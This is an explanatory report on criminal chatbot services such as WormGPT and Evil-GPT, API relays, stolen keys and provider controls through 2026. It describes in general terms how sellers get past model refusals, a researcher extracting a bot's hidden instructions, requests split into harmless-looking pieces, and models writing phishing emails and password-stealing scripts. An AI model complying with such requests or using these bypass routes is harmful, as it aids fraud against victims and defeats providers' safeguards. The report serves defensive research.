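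The best early count comes from the *Malla* study. Lin's team at Indiana University collected 13,353 listings from nine criminal marketplaces and forums, up to October 2023, and found 14 paid services. The team also found 198 free malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, public sites that host custom chatbots. It identified eight models behind these services, and 174 of the 198 free chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The earliest paid service it found appeared on 12 April 2023, two months after Check Point's report, so the search missed at least one earlier service.

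### Relays to a commercial API

Lin's team obtained nine of the paid services, two as free samples, and sent each the same 31 malicious requests three times. Six of the nine relayed requests to OpenAI models. The table shows how often they produced a phishing email that passed an automated readability test, and how often they produced code that compiled.

| Service | OpenAI model | Price | Readable phishing email | Code that compiled |
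| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evil-GPT | text-davinci-003 | $10 | 93% | 57% |
| DarkGPT | text-davinci-003 | $0.78 for 50 messages | 87% | 65% |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | $150 | 100% | 52% |
| EscapeGPT | gpt-3.5-turbo | $64.98 a month | 50% | 67% |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | $120 a month | 13% | 22% |
| XXXGPT | gpt-3.5-turbo | $90 a month | 0% | 5% |

Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, so the researchers could see how they worked. Both passed the buyer's request to the model without trying to get around refusals, and the model usually complied. Compared with OpenAI's own descriptions, this is more direct evidence that text-davinci-003, the model Check Point's bot reportedly used, would write a phishing email when asked.

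BadGPT and XXXGPT cost more than DarkGPT and mostly failed. EscapeGPT's seller had evidently got past the newer model's refusals at least some of the time. Only five of the 31 requests were for phishing emails, so those percentages are rough, and some of the difference may come from how each seller set up the service. But one would expect these results if refusal training made a relay a worse product.

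Relay sellers also depend on the provider keeping the model available. Evil-GPT, DarkGPT and WolfGPT stopped working in January 2024, when OpenAI retired the models they used.

GhostGPT, sold as a Telegram bot from late 2024, may have been another relay. Researchers at Abnormal Security, an email security company, thought it connected either to ChatGPT with its refusals bypassed or to an open-weight model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New GhostGPT AI Chatbot Facilitates Malware Creation and Phishing*. Buyers could start using it as soon as they paid. The sellers said they kept no record of what users did, but buyers could not check this. When the researchers asked for an email imitating the document-signing service DocuSign, the bot quickly wrote a convincing template. GhostGPT received thousands of views on forums, but views are weak evidence of how many people paid.

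The evidence is better for a bot that a seller called keanu advertised in February 2025. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, reported that the bot ran on the API of xAI's Grok model and that keanu had found a way past Grok's refusals. The bot wrote a phishing email and a script for collecting passwords from a Windows computer. Simonovich relied partly on the bot's own statement that it was Grok, which chatbots can get wrong, but he also got it to reveal the instructions its seller had added. A few days later those instructions had changed, apparently because keanu was trying to keep them secret.

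### WormGPT and open-weight models

Keanu sold the bot as WormGPT, a name taken from the best-known criminal chatbot of 2023. The original WormGPT went on sale on the English-language site Hack Forums in June of that year. It ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. OpenAI could not retire this model or ban the developer from using it.

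WormGPT cost €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private installation for €5,000, according to Sancho and Ciancaglini of the security company Trend Micro. Its developer told Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 customers had paid. Lin's team traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The team also paid for access but never received it, and forum members made the same complaint.

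The security firm SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email pressuring an employee to pay a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". By August the developer was adding restrictions on subjects including ransomware and financial crime, and told Krebs that he wanted people to see the service as uncensored rather than criminal. He shut it down that month, blaming media attention. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* quotes the closing announcement, which called WormGPT "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that anyone could get the same or better results by getting around ChatGPT's refusals.

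Other sellers took over the WormGPT name. Simonovich tested a second bot sold under it, advertised in October 2024, and concluded that it used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The bot also wrote a phishing email and a password-collecting script for him. Its Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, though people could join without buying anything.

CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) reports that the Russian security company Positive Technologies examined a WormGPT service and found that it used Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The company could not confirm the seller's claim that the service created viruses able to change their own code to avoid detection. Of more than 4,000 registered accounts, about 200, or one in 20, had a paid subscription. The seller of the 2023 bot needed about one in 14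 trial users to buy a block of queries, so at the WormGPT service's rate that seller would have lost money unless some customers bought more than once.

Oleg Skulkin of the security company Bi.Zone told CNews that ordinary subscriptions to such services cost $20 to $50 a month and the most expensive ones $1,000. *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (Antipov, 2026) reported an $8 subscription. Skulkin said that most customers were beginners, who paid so that they wouldn't have to get around a model's refusals or run a model themselves.

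Users of criminal chatbots also risked having their own data exposed. In February 2026 someone posted what they said was the user database of wormgpt.ai, a website with no verified connection to the original developer. According to SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, the post exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription records of more than 19,000 users.

### Stolen and resold access

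People were already selling stolen ChatGPT accounts in 2023. Sophos found many on Breach Forums, a site known for leaked data, but could not tell what buyers wanted them for. They might have used the accounts to run their own queries, searched old conversations for secrets, or tried the passwords on other sites.

Microsoft uncovered a more organised trade in API keys in late July 2024, when it discovered that people were using its customers' Azure OpenAI keys to generate prohibited content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. They had collected the keys from public websites where customers had exposed them. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and got a court order to seize a website the group relied on.

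Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of the people the company held responsible, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said some members of the network wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold access at different prices, and customers used them to generate content. The customers mostly wanted sexual images, often of celebrities, rather than phishing emails or malware. One person claimed in an email to Microsoft's lawyers that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft suspected that some people sending such emails were members trying to shift the blame.

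This arrangement solved two problems for sellers. Someone else paid for the requests, and the provider saw them arriving from an established customer.

Ordinary resale of accounts also continued. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, found an active trade in accounts for the main chatbots on criminal forums, partly because users kept reaching their usage limits and wanted cheap premium access. In the first half of 2026, the researchers also saw more scams in which sellers took money for access to Anthropic's Claude that they did not have.

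### Controls on APIs in late 2026

A relay seller first needs an account and a working key. OpenAI now requires organisations to verify their identity with a government-issued document before they can use some of its models. A rented phone number would not pass this check, and a seller who lost one account would find it harder to open another. But the seller could choose a model that does not require verification, persuade someone else to verify, or use a key stolen from a verified customer.

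The model may refuse a buyer's request after the seller's server forwards it. In 2023, the administrator of the forum XSS set up a chatbot on gpt-3.5-turbo to answer members' technical questions. Sophos reported that the bot refused when a member asked how to code malware.

EscapeGPT and keanu's bot showed that sellers can defeat refusals, but they may have to keep doing it. Hughes and colleagues found that after late 2024, forum members complained that methods for defeating refusals were hard to find and usually worked for a week at most. A relay seller can do that work for many buyers at once, which may be much of what the buyers are paying for.

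People can also get around a refusal by asking for malware in parts that look harmless individually. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT users who did this after the model refused to write malware. Their accounts were apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups, and they were trying to develop password stealers and a program for controlling a victim's computer remotely. A model that judges one request at a time will struggle with this, because an honest programmer might want the same code. OpenAI could also look at the accounts' wider activity, including evidence that the users had posted in a Telegram channel, and it banned the accounts.

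Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would send some requests to a weaker model. This would hurt a relay that sold advanced hacking help more than one that sold phishing emails, because models from 2022 could already write those. The weaker model might still refuse to write them, however. A seller could also disguise requests or move to a provider without such a safeguard.

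OpenAI can return moderation scores with a model's answer, so developers don't have to call the Moderation endpoint separately. When a criminal sells access through a chatbot, the seller's server receives the scores before it posts the answer in the chat, but the seller can ignore them.

The seller's server sends every user's requests under one API key. End-user identifiers could tell those users apart, but they are optional, so a seller can leave them out or make them up.

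Banning the seller's account stops the relay only until the seller finds another account. If the key is stolen, the account belongs to a victim. The provider can cancel the key to protect that customer, but the thief can still use another stolen key. Microsoft's lawsuit went further because it took away a website the group needed and identified some of the people involved.

None of these controls affects a seller who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. However, Hughes and colleagues found that forum users told one another such models were slower, needed a lot of computing power and were generally much less useful than the mainstream ones.

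### How much criminals used these services

In 2023 many members of criminal forums were unimpressed by these chatbots. Sophos looked at four such forums and found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of them, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Some members called WormGPT and its competitor FraudGPT scams, and one warned others against paying for basic ways around ChatGPT's refusals. Sophos noted that Trend Micro had also found that much of the discussion was about defeating refusals. Sophos saw little sign that forum members were inventing new methods for this, and pointed out that people also shared such methods widely on social media.

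Tests in the *Malla* study also suggest the products were mediocre. Lin's team showed 83 people legitimate emails, phishing emails written by the criminal chatbots, and real phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails and 69% of the older ones. They did not see sender addresses or links, which people often use to spot phishing, so the experiment tested only the writing. None of the programs the services produced to attack two specific software flaws worked.

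The team then looked for the chatbots' output in real attacks and found no match. It had large collections of malware and web pages to search, but only 71 recent phishing emails. Because a service can generate many versions of the same email, this search could easily have missed real use.

Hughes and colleagues analysed 97,895 AI-related forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025, reading more than 3,000 closely, and later extended the data to July 2026. Discussion of criminal chatbots had declined since early 2024. Most of it was requests for free access, speculation, and complaints that the tools could not produce working code without expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used the chatbots to learn or to build working tools.

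Some security companies give a different impression. In June 2026 Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, described a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web (Muncaster, 2026, in *Infosecurity Europe*). Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, presented WormGPT 4 as part of a shift towards specialised commercial tools. Both may be right about what is on sale, but sellers can launch many products without attracting many customers, and renaming an existing model costs little.

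Studies of public forums may also miss the most capable criminals. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see invitation-only groups, and that people who had found a profitable method might keep quiet about it. But they argued that if the tools worked well, forum members would have started selling guides and add-ons for them, and they did not find any.

Criminals mostly adopted the same AI products as everyone else. From January 2026, forum members began using Claude on a large scale, usually for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. The Russian-speaking groups that OpenAI banned had used ChatGPT directly. Hughes and colleagues found the largest effects in fraud and spam, where people used AI to write messages to victims, run fake social media accounts and fill websites with text.
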